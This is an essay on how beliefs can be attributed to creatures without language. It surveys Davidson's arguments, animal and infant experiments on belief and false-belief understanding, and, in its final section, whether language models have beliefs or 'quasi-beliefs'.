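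What people already know matters too. Tobias Richter, Sascha Schroeder and Britta Wöhrmann (2009), in "You Don't Have to Believe Everything You Read", found that distraction did not stop participants from rejecting claims, such as that soft soap is edible, that clashed with what they firmly knew. Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder (2013), in "Spinoza's Error", had participants study trivia from sources that told only truths, only falsehoods or a mixture of the two. Those who knew in advance how reliable each source was remembered truth and falsity equally well, even a week later. Marion Vorms and her colleagues repeated the Hopi experiment with added implausible statements in "Plausibility Matters" (2022). The bias towards "true" did not extend to the implausible statements, which participants seemed to treat as false from the start.

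These results make it unlikely that understanding always involves accepting. They are still consistent with the weaker claim that people who are busy and have no reason for doubt often go along with what they read. Even if Gilbert were right, his participants were adults who already understood English and had many beliefs about stars and robbers. His results could help explain how people like that form a new belief, but not how anyone forms a first one.

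### The dog and the oak

Davidson introduced a further condition on having beliefs with a story from Norman Malcolm. A dog is chasing a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and disappears up a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see the cat swerve, so it rears up against the oak and barks into the branches. Malcolm thought we would all say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, he also held that a dog can think that a cat is in a tree even though the thought never occurs to it the way thoughts suddenly occur to us.

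In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson discusses a dog that seems to believe a cat went up an oak, which happens to be the oldest tree in sight. He asks whether the dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, or up the same tree as last time. Such differences matter with people. Someone may believe that Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals without believing that the first postmaster general of the United States did, even though Franklin was the first postmaster general, and we can find this out by asking. In "Thought and Talk" (1975), Davidson wrote that without speech, "the evidence will not be adequate to justify the fine distinctions" we make when we attribute thoughts.

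He also doubted that we could say what the dog's belief was about. A belief about a cat, like the herdsman's beliefs about goats, would depend on many other beliefs. No particular one is required, but without them the dog could just as well be thinking about the surface of a cat. This is a demanding form of premise 3. Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that, if a belief's subject depended on so much background, no two people could have beliefs about the same thing, since no two people share all their other beliefs.

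Davidson said that his remarks about fine distinctions "do not constitute an argument" that dogs have no beliefs. His main argument has two steps:

1. To have a belief, a creature must have the concept of belief.
2. To have the concept of belief, a creature must have a language.

It follows that a dog without language has no beliefs. Davidson's requirement is much stronger than the original one. Premise 2 of the original argument required a child who believes that the cat is asleep to have the concepts of cat and sleep. Davidson also requires her to have the concept of *belief*, which is not part of that proposition.

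Davidson defends the first step by appealing to surprise. Suppose I believe there is a coin in my pocket, then empty the pocket and find nothing. If I am surprised, he says, I must realise that what I believed was false, which I can't do without the concept of belief. For the second step, he argues that a creature with this concept must understand that things are a certain way whatever anyone thinks. The only way he could see to get this idea is by comparing one's own responses to something with another person's. He calls this *triangulation*, because it involves two people and the object they both respond to, and he thinks it depends on their talking to each other.

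### Where Davidson's argument fails

Carruthers gives an account of surprise that doesn't require a concept of belief. On his account, when a person who believes there is a coin in her pocket finds the pocket empty, a mechanism compares the content of her belief with what she now sees. It detects the conflict, widens her eyes, makes her alert and directs her attention to the pocket. The mechanism does not have to represent the fact that she believed there was a coin. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Tye and John Searle agree that a creature can revise its beliefs without being aware that it is doing so.

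Davidson could insist that this is only startle, and that real surprise includes the thought "I was wrong". Perhaps it does, but then we need a reason to think that every believer must be capable of real surprise. Dogs evidently respond when things are not as they expected. If that response is enough for belief, it seems a creature can have beliefs without having the concept of belief. If it is not enough, Davidson has simply assumed that belief requires something more sophisticated.

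Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, argues that Davidson's case depends on an ambiguity in "the concept of belief". In its most demanding sense, having this concept means understanding that other people can have false beliefs and act on them. On the traditional evidence, children fail tests of this until about four, yet two- and three-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed". It would be absurd to deny that they have beliefs, so in this sense the first step, that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief, is false. If newer tests correctly show that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk, the second step, that having the concept requires language, is false instead.

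In its least demanding sense, having the concept means only appreciating that things can be different from how one takes them to be. It is easier to accept that every believer must do that. But babies and monkeys look longer at events that violate their expectations, and Roskies takes this as evidence that they appreciate the difference without language. (If Carruthers is right, looking longer does not show even this much. That would not help Davidson, since he would lose surprise as a reason for accepting his first step.)

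An intermediate sense of "the concept of belief" is the ability to attribute states of mind to oneself or others without fully understanding false belief. Roskies finds no good reason why a believer must have this ability. Surely a creature has to be able to believe things before it can have beliefs about its beliefs. Each of Davidson's two steps is plausible in some sense of "the concept of belief", but no single sense makes both true, and the conclusion does not follow if the sense changes between them.

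Others have questioned the steps separately. Robert Lurz points out that people attribute beliefs to dogs all the time. Davidson may have shown that we are not justified in doing so, but triangulation requires only that a creature attribute beliefs to others, justifiably or not. If we can attribute a belief to a dog that says nothing, another animal might in principle do the same. *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002) expresses doubt that the concept of belief deserves such special significance. Davidson himself admitted that he could not prove the second step, that a grasp of objective truth comes only through communication, but said he had no idea how else one might arrive at it.

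Glock (2000), in *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, finds the argument from the concept of belief "uncompelling" but thinks we can learn from Davidson's remarks about fine distinctions and background beliefs. In Glock's view, animals can have simple thoughts, but our descriptions of these thoughts never quite fit, because the words we have to use are connected in ways that go beyond anything the animal does.

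### How finely we can describe a belief

Some distinctions that Davidson thought hopeless are easy to draw if we treat contents as ways of dividing up possibilities. Suppose the cat may be in the oak or the maple, and either tree may be the older.

| Possibility | "The cat is in the oak" | "The cat is in the oldest tree" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat in oak, oak older | True | True |
| Cat in oak, maple older | True | False |
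| Cat in maple, oak older | False | False |
| Cat in maple, maple older | False | True |

If the maple is older than the oak, the two propositions can't both be true. A woman whose neighbour has phoned to say that the cat is in the oldest tree will walk to the maple if she learns that it is older. The dog will keep barking at the oak. It can't detect the age of a tree, so nothing it does could depend on which tree is older. This is a good reason not to say that it believes the cat is in the oldest tree. It is harder to rule out that the dog believes the cat is in the same tree as last time, since dogs remember places, but we could test this by arranging a few chases in which the cat uses different trees.

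The word "oak" is still too specific, because the dog presumably can't tell oaks from maples. Colin Allen, Marc Bekoff and José Bermúdez have argued that we can deal with this by studying what an animal can tell apart, then stipulating that the words we use to describe its beliefs mean no more than that. If the dog treats a lamp post that a cat has run up exactly as it would treat a tree trunk, "tree" should mean something like "tall thing a cat can climb". David Armstrong instead suggested that when we say the dog believes the cat is up the tree, we usually just want to identify the cat, the tree and the relation between them, without claiming to describe how the dog thinks of them.

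Experiments on what the dog can discriminate will not distinguish every pair of contents. "The cat is in the tree" and "the tree has a cat in it" are true in the same possibilities, and it is hard to imagine a dog doing anything that would favour one over the other. In people, even differences of this kind can show. A pupil may see at once that 9,139 is odd but need to work out on paper whether 37 divides it, though both are true in every possibility. Attributing such finely distinguished contents requires evidence of how the agent represents things, and speech and writing are by far the best evidence we have of that. Davidson seems right about this, and it is the part of his case that survives the objections to his main argument.

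It does not follow that the dog has no belief. In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (1979), Stephen Stich ends up inclined toward both answers and offers a remark in the spirit of his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." His hesitation makes sense if a belief must have content we can state exactly in English. But we can be unsure how to describe what the dog believes and still have excellent reason to think it takes the cat to be up in the oak. The dog stays at the foot of the tree after the cat is out of sight, and it would leave at once if the cat appeared in the maple.

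Words can also make a belief look more precise than it is. If Bob recites the doctrine of the Trinity perfectly, his teacher may record it word for word as his belief. She then knows which sentence he trusts, but to find out what he thinks it would mean for three persons to be one God, she has to ask him a question he hasn't been taught to answer.

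## Tests without words: infants and animals

Bob's teacher can ask him another question, but nobody can question a rat or a baby, so researchers have to arrange situations in which a creature with a certain belief would act differently from one without it. Some of these experiments test whether a creature has beliefs at all, and others test whether it grasps what somebody else believes. Experimenters treat these as separate questions, although Davidson thought a creature could not have beliefs without the concept of belief. For example, a rat might believe that pressing a lever brings food without grasping what other rats believe.

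### When an act shows belief and desire

In "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson asked when we may explain an animal's act by saying that it wanted something and believed the act would get it. They proposed two criteria. As evidence of the belief, the act must depend on its consequences, so the animal changes what it does if the act stops producing the outcome or begins to prevent it. The act must also depend on how much the animal values the outcome, and it is evidence of the desire if the animal stops when the outcome becomes worthless to it.

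The criteria exclude some behaviour that seems to be guided by belief, such as a chick running to its food. Wayne Hershberger (1986) fed chicks from a particular cup, then put them in an alley where the cup moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as fast. The chicks could reach the cup only by walking away from it, but they kept running after it. Heyes and Dickinson concluded that a chick's approach to food does not depend on a belief about what approaching achieves.

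In some experiments, an animal gets food after a signal only if it stays away from the place where the food arrives. Each time it stays away, food follows the signal again, which can revive its tendency to approach. Rewarding the animal for staying away can therefore make it approach, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it knew what its actions achieved.

The chicks could also have believed that running towards food would bring them closer to it, and been unable to give up that belief. In a normal farmyard it is true, and people also cling to beliefs that have always served them. So failing the test doesn't prove that an animal has no beliefs. But it removes our reason for attributing this one to the chicks, because a simple tendency to run towards food would produce everything they did.

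### Making the reward worthless

Rats have passed a test of this kind. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and gave them another kind free, whether or not they pressed. Then, away from the lever, they made some rats ill after eating the food they had worked for, and the others ill after eating the free food. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it now produced nothing. The rats that had learned to dislike the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

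According to an old theory of learning, they should have pressed just as much. The theory holds that a reward strengthens a connection between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing, but that the rat learns nothing about what the reward was. The illness happened when no lever was present, so it could not have weakened the connection. The free food also rules out the illness itself as the reason one group pressed less, because all the rats had been ill and had come to dislike something.

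Pressing the lever delivered no food in the final test, so both groups had the same experience there, and the difference between them must come from what they had learned earlier. If pressing had still delivered food, a rat with only the old connection would have pressed, received a pellet it now found disgusting, and learned during the test to press less. The natural explanation for the difference is that the rats combined two pieces of information, that pressing brings this food and that this food is nasty, though they had learned them at different times and had never experienced the lever and the illness together.

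In 1996, Dickinson and colleagues trained rats to push a single pole one way for one food and the other way for another. When the researchers made one of the foods unattractive, the rats pushed less in the direction that had produced it. The rats must have retained something about which action brought which food. Rats might avoid a lever in disgust merely because it reminds them of the food, but that could not explain this result, since they pushed the same pole for both foods.

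Some lever presses fail the test. Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less once they disliked the food, but rats that had made 500 did not. After enough practice, pressing had apparently become a habit. Anyone watching the two groups before they came to dislike the food would have seen the same movement and could not have told that only one group was pressing to get the food.

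The desire also depends on more than hunger. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press for pellets and then tested them, again without food, when they were less hungry. The reduced hunger had no detectable effect on their pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets when they were not hungry. It seems that a rat has to discover that the pellets are less good on a full stomach before being full affects its pressing. An observer who assumed that a well-fed rat no longer wanted pellets might see it pressing and wrongly conclude that it expected something else.

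These experiments are good evidence that rats act on beliefs about the effects of what they do, but they give much less information about how rats represent those effects.

### Taking away the evidence

A believer should also change its mind for good reasons. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested this with chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island, Uganda. They hid food and gave the chimpanzees conflicting clues about where it was. Each chimpanzee chose a container after one clue and could choose again after another.

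*The evolution of rationality* (Krywko, 2025) describes five experiments with chimpanzees. In two of them, one container had a weak clue, such as crumbs nearby, and the other had a strong one, such as a rattle when shaken. Chimpanzees that got the weak clue first usually switched containers after getting the strong one, while those that got the strong clue first usually kept their choice. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, thinks many other animals would pass this test. An animal could pass just by going wherever the most exciting clue had been.

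The other experiments make this explanation less plausible. In one, the chimpanzees heard a rattle from one container, saw food through a glass pane in another, and got no clue about a third. When the experimenters removed the container with the visible food, the chimpanzees chose the one that had rattled. They had evidently remembered the weaker clue even though the stronger one favored a different container. In the next experiment, hearing the same rattle again did not make them more likely to choose that container, but 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* explains that new information did, such as the sight of a second piece of food dropping into a box. If clues merely added excitement, a second rattle should have had the same effect.

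In the last experiment, the chimpanzees learned that a clue had been misleading. They heard a rattle from one container, saw a trail of peanuts leading to the other, and chose the one that rattled. The experimenter then took a stone out of it, and most of the chimpanzees switched to the other container.

The stone removes the rattle's support for the first container, but it is not evidence that the food is in the other one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the two containers are equally likely at the start, that the rattle makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of the first, and that the peanuts then divide those odds by 3. The odds are now 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75 for the first container. Once the rattle is attributed to the stone, the factor of 9 disappears and the peanuts alone lower the probability to 0.25. Philosophers call information like the stone an *undermining defeater*, because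 it takes away the support for a belief. An *overriding defeater* is direct evidence that the belief is false, such as the sight of the empty container.

*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a talk abstract on this research, also describes a visual version. The chimpanzees saw what looked like food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed a screen with a picture of an apple stuck to it. In the controls, the screen was transparent, or a leaf came out of the rattling container instead of a stone. The 22 chimpanzees switched significantly more often when the discovery explained the clue away, so they were not just reacting to the experimenter revealing something. Engelmann told Krywko that 20 animals took part in all five experiments and followed the evidence in about 80 per cent of cases.

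Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees evaluate their evidence by reflecting on it. In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, Engelmann says that it is very hard to explain their behavior any other way. But the chimpanzee may have been thinking only about the container. If it thinks something hard inside made the rattle, and then sees that the hard thing is a stone, it no longer has a reason to expect food there. It must connect the stone with the earlier noise to work this out, but it does not have to think about its own belief or about evidence as such. The result strongly supports the claim that chimpanzees have beliefs that depend on one another in a sensible way, and more weakly supports the claim that they know they have beliefs.

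*Nonverbal Rationality?* reports that two-year-old children, dogs and pigs did less well, responding to unreliability but not selectively. Christopher Krupenye, who also studies apes, agrees with Engelmann that the chimpanzees show some kind of reflection, but leaves its content open. He thinks the chimpanzees may think mainly in pictures. The same difficulty arose with the dog and the oak, and the evidence from the stone doesn't resolve it.

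Chimpanzees seem to respond less to disagreement than children do. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees and five-year-old children both looked into two boxes again when a new view conflicted with their first choice. When a partner pointed to the other box, the children looked again but the chimpanzees did not. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* describes a later experiment in which chimpanzees could see whether a competitor had evidence for its choice, but not what the evidence was. They changed their own choice more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did. The effect was barely significant, but if it holds up, chimpanzees pay attention to what others are in a position to know.

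### Where will Maxi look?

An observer usually can't tell whether one creature is attributing a *true* belief to another. Suppose a child knows that the chocolate is in the cupboard and predicts that her brother will look there. She may have thought about what he believes, or only about where the chocolate is. Several philosophers, including Dennett, pointed this out in 1978 in response to an article that asked whether chimpanzees have a "theory of mind". They suggested testing with false beliefs, because then the belief and the facts lead to different predictions.

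Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the suggestion into an experiment in "Beliefs about Beliefs" (1983). In one of their stories, Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother uses some of it for a cake and puts the rest in a different cupboard. The experimenter asks where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the correct cupboard in both stories they heard, but 57 per cent of children aged four to six did, as did 86 per cent of those aged six to nine. With simpler stories, most children pass at about four or five.

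The younger children pointed to where the chocolate was. They were not guessing, because some of them would then have been right by luck. Wimmer and Perner also asked what Maxi would say if he wanted to keep his brother from finding the chocolate. Most of the children who had predicted his search correctly also realised that he would name a place where *he* thought it was not. They could have predicted his search with a simple rule, such as that people look for things where they left them, but that rule would not tell them what he would say to his brother. It is therefore reasonable to say that they understood what he believed.

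### Infants who are only watched

A three-year-old may fail a false-belief test because she doesn't follow the story or the question. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon avoided words in "Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?" (2005). In their method, called *violation of expectation*, a longer look counts as a sign of surprise.

The 56 infants watched a woman hide a toy slice of watermelon in a green box and later reach into the box as if to get it. In some conditions, the toy moved to a yellow box while she could not see. When she came back, she reached into one of the boxes and the scene stopped. If she had not seen the toy move, infants looked longer when she reached into the yellow box, where the toy was, than when she reached into the green one. If she had seen it move, they looked longer when she reached into the green box. Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that the infants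 expected her to act on her belief, whether it was true or false.

Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra (2007) measured where children looked *before* somebody acted. They showed 25-month-olds a film in which an actor saw a puppet hide a ball and then turned away while the puppet removed it. When she turned back, 17 of the 20 children looked first at the window she would reach through if she thought the ball was where she had last seen it. *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (2022) measured toddlers' preferences instead. Toddlers watched two agents open boxes for someone who wanted a particular toy. If the agents had not seen the toys change places, the toddlers preferred the one who opened the box where the toy used to be, even though it was no longer there.

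By then the original results were in doubt. Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy (2018) reviewed 65 published and unpublished studies and found more partial and failed replications than complete successes. Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, discusses a failed repetition of the 2007 experiment that involved two laboratories, a large sample and some of the original authors. In several of these studies, many children did not look ahead to where an actor would go when no false belief was involved, so their looks in the main test were little evidence of what they thought the actor believed.

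To settle the matter, researchers who disagreed about the early findings formed a collaboration called ManyBabies 2 and designed a new test together. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) report its first main results in a preprint, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*. They began with the easier distinction between someone who knows where a thing is and someone who does not, and did not yet test false beliefs.

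The collaboration's full manuscript, reprinted by Zimmer, one of its members, describes films in which a bear chases a mouse through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each exit. The mouse comes out of one exit and hides in the box there, then moves to the other box. In one condition the bear sees the move, and in the other it is away and sees neither hiding place. The bear then enters the tunnel, and a camera records which exit the viewer watches. The test included 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults.

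| Share of looking time at the exit by the mouse | Bear knows where the mouse is | Bear does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

These percentages are based on the statistical model's estimates and count only looks at the two exits. The adults did what the researchers had predicted. The toddlers expected the bear to go to the mouse in both conditions, and looked at the mouse's exit *more* when the bear could not have known the mouse was there. The data were about 21 times as likely under a model with this difference as under one without it, though the evidence from the toddlers' first looks was much weaker.

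Other experiments suggest that toddlers can tell knowledge from ignorance, so this result alone doesn't show that they can't. The films may have been too hard to follow. While the mouse changed boxes, adults often looked back and forth between the mouse and the bear, but toddlers mostly watched the mouse, so they may have missed whether the bear was watching. The bear was also away for longer when it was ignorant, which gave the toddlers more time to forget the first box. But the toddlers had looked to the correct exit in the simpler films at the start, so they understood that the bear was after the mouse. This is the best-controlled test of its kind so far, and its results don't support the claim that toddlers use what others know to predict how those others will act.

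The adults' result also suggests another possible explanation for the findings of the false-belief experiments. The ignorant bear had no reason to think that the mouse was in the empty box, yet adults spent 62 per cent of the time looking at that exit. They may have assumed that someone who doesn't know where a thing is will go to the wrong place. In Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment, an infant who made this assumption would also expect the woman to reach into the empty box, without attributing any belief to her.

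### Why looks and answers disagree

If at least some of the infant results are sound, we have to explain why a child who looks in the right place at two gives the wrong answer at three.

Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) review the evidence that infants can reason about what others know and falsely believe. The most direct reading of this evidence is that infants already understand false beliefs, and that the questions make the task too hard for three-year-olds. *Is Implicit Theory of Mind the 'Real Deal'?* (2016) describes one version of this view. On this account, the child considers what Maxi might believe, but a selection process chooses the child's own belief unless the child is able to inhibit it. Three-year-olds usually can't, so they point to where the chocolate is. Infants who only watch don't have to select an answer.

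If this is right, three-year-olds should do better when there is less to inhibit. Peipei Setoh, Rose Scott and Renée Baillargeon (2016) told two-and-a-half-year-olds a story in which someone took a girl's apple away to an unknown place. The children also practised answering questions that began with "where". When the experimenters asked where the girl would look for her apple, most of the children pointed to where she had left it.

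We can use the examiner's calculation to judge how persuasive this is. Suppose that in the usual task a child who understands false beliefs still answers wrongly 80 per cent of the time, and a child who doesn't understand them answers correctly 10 per cent of the time. A wrong answer then multiplies the odds that she understands by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.9, so it is hardly evidence. In the easier task, suppose that a child who understands answers wrongly only 10 per cent of the time. A child who doesn't understand may now be right by luck half the time, up from 10 per cent, because the apple is no longer in either of the places she can point to and so doesn't draw her to the wrong one. A correct answer therefore multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.5, or 1.8.

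Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed in 2009 that people have two systems for keeping track of minds. One is fast, works from infancy and takes little effort, but handles only a few kinds of fact. It records where someone last encountered an object and predicts that the person will act as if the object were still there. The other develops later, is slow and flexible, and attributes beliefs properly. Rakoczy draws a similar contrast in general terms, describing explicit abilities as roughly those that people can use flexibly in inference and planning. On this account, where people look depends on the fast system and how they answer questions depends on the slow one, which would explain why the two measures disagree.

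Unlike the other proposal, Apperly and Butterfill's predicts that the fast system should fail when someone is wrong about what a thing *is*. Jason Low and Joseph Watts (2013) showed people a toy robot that was blue on one side and red on the other. A man who could see only one side at a time would think that there were two robots. Four-year-olds and adults could say what he would do, but they did not look ahead to where his mistake would lead him. This fits the prediction, though attempts to repeat the experiment are among the disappointing ones in Kulke and Rakoczy's review.

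A more sceptical explanation is that the infants' looks have little to do with minds. Perner and Ted Ruffman suggested in 2005 that infants may have learned that people look for things where they last saw them, as they might learn any other regularity. Heyes argued in 2014 that some of the results could come from novelty, since a scene holds infants' attention when its colours, shapes and movements differ from what they remember. Infants in different conditions had seen different movements, so different things would have seemed new to them.

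The poor record of replication makes the sceptical explanations more attractive, but it does not favour any one of them. If infants reliably followed the rule about where people last saw things, or if the tasks drew on a fast, effortless system, the experiments should replicate. The idea that the tasks are too demanding can explain almost any failure, which makes it hard to test. The findings about older children are much more reliable. Poulin-Dubois (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Childhood*, describes a gradual progression from understanding basic desires to understanding false beliefs. A child who can say where Maxi will look, and what he will say to his brother, has reached the end of that progression.

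### What a rival has seen

Apes can't take Wimmer and Perner's test, but researchers can watch how they compete for food. A low-ranking chimpanzee will normally leave food alone if a dominant one is going for it. In "Do Chimpanzees Know What Conspecifics Know?" (2001), Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello put a low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one in rooms on either side of a middle room, where a person hid food behind one of two barriers. The low-ranking chimpanzee always saw the food being hidden, and could see whether the dominant one was watching.

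The low-ranking chimpanzee took the food more often when its dominant rival had not seen it hidden, or had seen it hidden in one place but had not seen it moved to another. In a further test, one dominant chimpanzee watched the food being hidden, and then another that had not watched took its place. The low-ranking animal went for the food more often after this swap than when the original rival stayed, so it must have kept track of *which* rival had been watching. It had a short head start, so it could not just have waited to see where the rival went.

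Hare and his colleagues did not find that chimpanzees distinguished a rival with a false belief from one that simply didn't know. Juliane Kaminski, Call and Tomasello looked for this distinction in 2008, and chimpanzees again passed the test of knowledge but failed the test of false belief. This fits the view that animals and children track knowledge before belief.

Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued in 2003 and 2004 that experiments of this kind can't show that chimpanzees understand seeing or knowing at all. The low-ranking chimpanzee can observe that its rival was present and facing the food, but not what the rival saw. It might infer that the rival saw the food and will therefore go for it. It could equally have learned that a rival who was facing food will go for it, without any idea of seeing. Any observable sign that would lead a mindreader to attribute a state of mind could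 lead a reader of behaviour directly to the same prediction, so the two animals would act alike in every such test. Philosophers call this the *logical problem*.

One reply is to count the rules that a reader of behaviour would need. Suppose there are four signs that a rival has seen some food, such as facing it, standing near it or peering round a barrier, and five ways a rival that has seen food may behave. An animal that connects each sign directly with each kind of behaviour needs 4 × 5 = 20 rules, while one with a single state standing for "he has seen it" needs only 9, 4 connecting the signs to that state and 5 connecting the state to the behaviours. The advantage of the single state grows with the number of signs and responses. Andrew Whiten argued along these lines in the 1990s, and Bennett had a similar motive in searching for what unifies an animal's responses.

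This makes it less likely that chimpanzees rely on a long list of separate rules. But Povinelli and his colleagues can accept that there is a single state and still deny that it represents anything mental. It might instead represent something like "his face was turned that way with nothing in between".

### Films for apes

Fifteen years after the experiment with rivals, Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues tested apes with films in "Great Apes Anticipate That Other Individuals Will Act According to False Beliefs" (2016). In one film, a person in an ape costume hits a man and hides in one of two haystacks. While the man is away fetching a stick, the costumed figure leaves the haystack and runs off. The man then comes back and walks towards the haystacks, and an eye-tracker records which one the watching ape looks at first.

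Of the 30 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans that looked at either haystack, 20 looked first at the one where the man had last seen the figure. If apes looked at random, a result at least this uneven would occur about 10 per cent of the time. In another film, the figure stole an object and hid it in a box. Of the 22 apes that looked at either box, 17 looked first at the one where the man had last seen the object. A result at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 2 per cent of the time.

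Both haystacks were empty when the man returned, so the apes were not simply looking at the place where the figure was, as the toddlers seem to have done with the mouse. They also could not have been assuming that ignorant people go to the wrong place, because both haystacks were wrong. Heyes objected that the apes might be responding to the colours and movements in the films. In 2017 the researchers replaced the people with moving shapes that followed the same paths, and the apes no longer looked to one side more than the other.

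This doesn't answer Povinelli and Vonk's objection, because the apes could have learned that people search for a thing where they last faced it. Heyes had proposed a way round the problem in 1998, and Povinelli and Vonk recommended a version of it. An experimenter gives an animal two unfamiliar objects that look alike except in colour, such as two pairs of goggles, and the animal discovers by wearing them that it can see through one and not the other. The experimenter then tests what it expects of someone else who wears them. The animal has never watched anyone behave in these goggles, so it can't have learned a rule about how they affect behaviour and has to rely on what it could see when it wore them.

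Kano, Krupenye and colleagues ran a test of this kind in "Great Apes Use Self-Experience to Anticipate an Agent's Action in a False-Belief Test" (2019). Some apes were given a barrier that looked solid from a distance but was see-through close up, and others were given one that looked the same but was solid. All the apes then watched a film in which an actor went behind a similar-looking barrier and an object left the place where it had been when he went behind it. When the actor came out to search, apes that had experienced the solid barrier tended to look at that place, while those that had experienced the see-through one did not.

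Every ape saw the same actor turn the same way behind what looked like the same barrier, so the difference can't come from a rule about his movements. This is the strongest reply so far to the logical problem. But Robert Lurz had already argued that such tests would not be conclusive, because an ape might learn from its own experience that the solid barrier interrupts the line between a face and an object, and expect people to be guided only by things at the end of an uninterrupted line. The ape would then be relying on a fact about the surroundings, not about the actor's mind. Yet if an ape can tell that the line is interrupted only from its own failure to see through the barrier, and uses this to predict what someone else will do, it is doing much of what we mean by understanding that the other person couldn't see.

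It is less clear that the apes attributed a *belief* to the actor. Apperly and Butterfill's fast system would produce the same looks by recording only where the actor last encountered the object. Researchers could separate the two explanations by using an actor who mistakes one object for another, as in the test with the two-coloured robot.

### Pointing for someone who doesn't know

Looks are easy to measure, but an ape gains nothing by looking. In "Bonobos Point More for Ignorant than Knowledgeable Social Partners" (2025), Luke Townrow and Krupenye gave three bonobos a reason to act. A bonobo watched someone put a treat under one of three cups while Townrow, sitting opposite, either watched too or had his view blocked. He then waited ten seconds, asked where the treat was, and gave it to the bonobo if he found it. When he had not seen where the treat was hidden, the bonobos pointed to the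 right cup on about 20 per cent more of the trials, and about a second and a half sooner.

Hare's low-ranking chimpanzees took advantage of a rival's ignorance, whereas these bonobos told a partner what he needed to know to help them. A bonobo that was merely excited by the treat would have pointed equally often in both conditions. But all three had lived closely with people for years, and at least one, Kanzi, was famous for his training with symbols, so we can't assume that other bonobos would do the same. The three might also have learned that a person behind a screen needs a hint before they get any food. Letting them look through different screens beforehand, as Kano's apes did, would help rule that out.

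Townrow also never had a false belief about where the treat was. He would have had one if he had seen it go under one cup and missed its move to another. A bonobo that noticed only that he didn't know where the treat was would then have the same reason to point as before. One that realised where he thought it was might point before he started to reach, or try to stop him when he reached for the wrong cup.

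## Comparing what language models say with what they choose

A *language model* is a neural network that developers train to continue text, and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Unlike a bonobo, which can only point to a cup, a language model will answer almost any question about what it thinks. If a doctor asks one how likely a patient is to have kidney disease, it may reply "about 30 per cent". She then has to decide how far she can use that reply to predict what else the model will do.

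When a person says she expects rain, we assume she is reporting her own opinion. A language model learned to produce the same words from text in which other people reported theirs. It might write "I expect rain" because people often answer questions about the weather that way, even if nothing else it does depends on whether it will rain.

The people who wrote the text that models learn from also disagreed with one another. According to *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), a model does not start out committed to any particular set of beliefs, but the text it is continuing narrows down what a hypothetical author would believe. If it is continuing a letter from someone who thinks the Earth is flat, it will probably keep writing as someone who believes that. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) recommends thinking of a chat system as playing a character or, more subtly, as keeping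 open many characters that fit the conversation so far. A model's answers may also depend on wording, so that it gives one answer when asked for a probability and an incompatible one when offered a bet.

Murray Shanahan argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that a bare model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts what comes next in a sequence. He thinks it makes sense to ask whether a whole dialogue system has beliefs, but he says a simple one does not, because it doesn't inhabit the world we talk about. If we ask it whether a pot is full of water, it can't go and look. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he allows that less caution is needed as systems acquire cameras and robot bodies. A system that can open a file to check its contents already seems a little closer to someone who can look into the pot.

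Models are easier to study than people in one respect, because a researcher can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, each time in a new conversation with no record of the others. The woman with the umbrella would remember what she had said and might take her umbrella just to be consistent.

### Quasi-beliefs and what has them

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, introduces the term *quasi-belief* to discuss these systems without first settling whether they have minds. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes it. Interpretationists would say that this is what belief is, but Chalmers leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. A programmer can then ask whether a model quasi-believes that it is writing for Windows or for Linux, which will affect the code it produces, without deciding whether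 the model really has beliefs.

The term "quasi-belief" doesn't imply that models lack real beliefs. That claim would need a separate argument. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism attributes mental states to artificial systems too freely. Someone who agrees can still accept that models have quasi-beliefs. Denying this too would require showing that the models' behaviour is too unstable to interpret, and Chalmers thinks it is consistent enough to interpret in many areas.

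We also need to know what has the quasi-belief. Suppose a user mentions that she is allergic to nuts, and ten minutes later the model leaves nuts out of a recipe. Something quasi-believes that she is allergic. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review the candidates.

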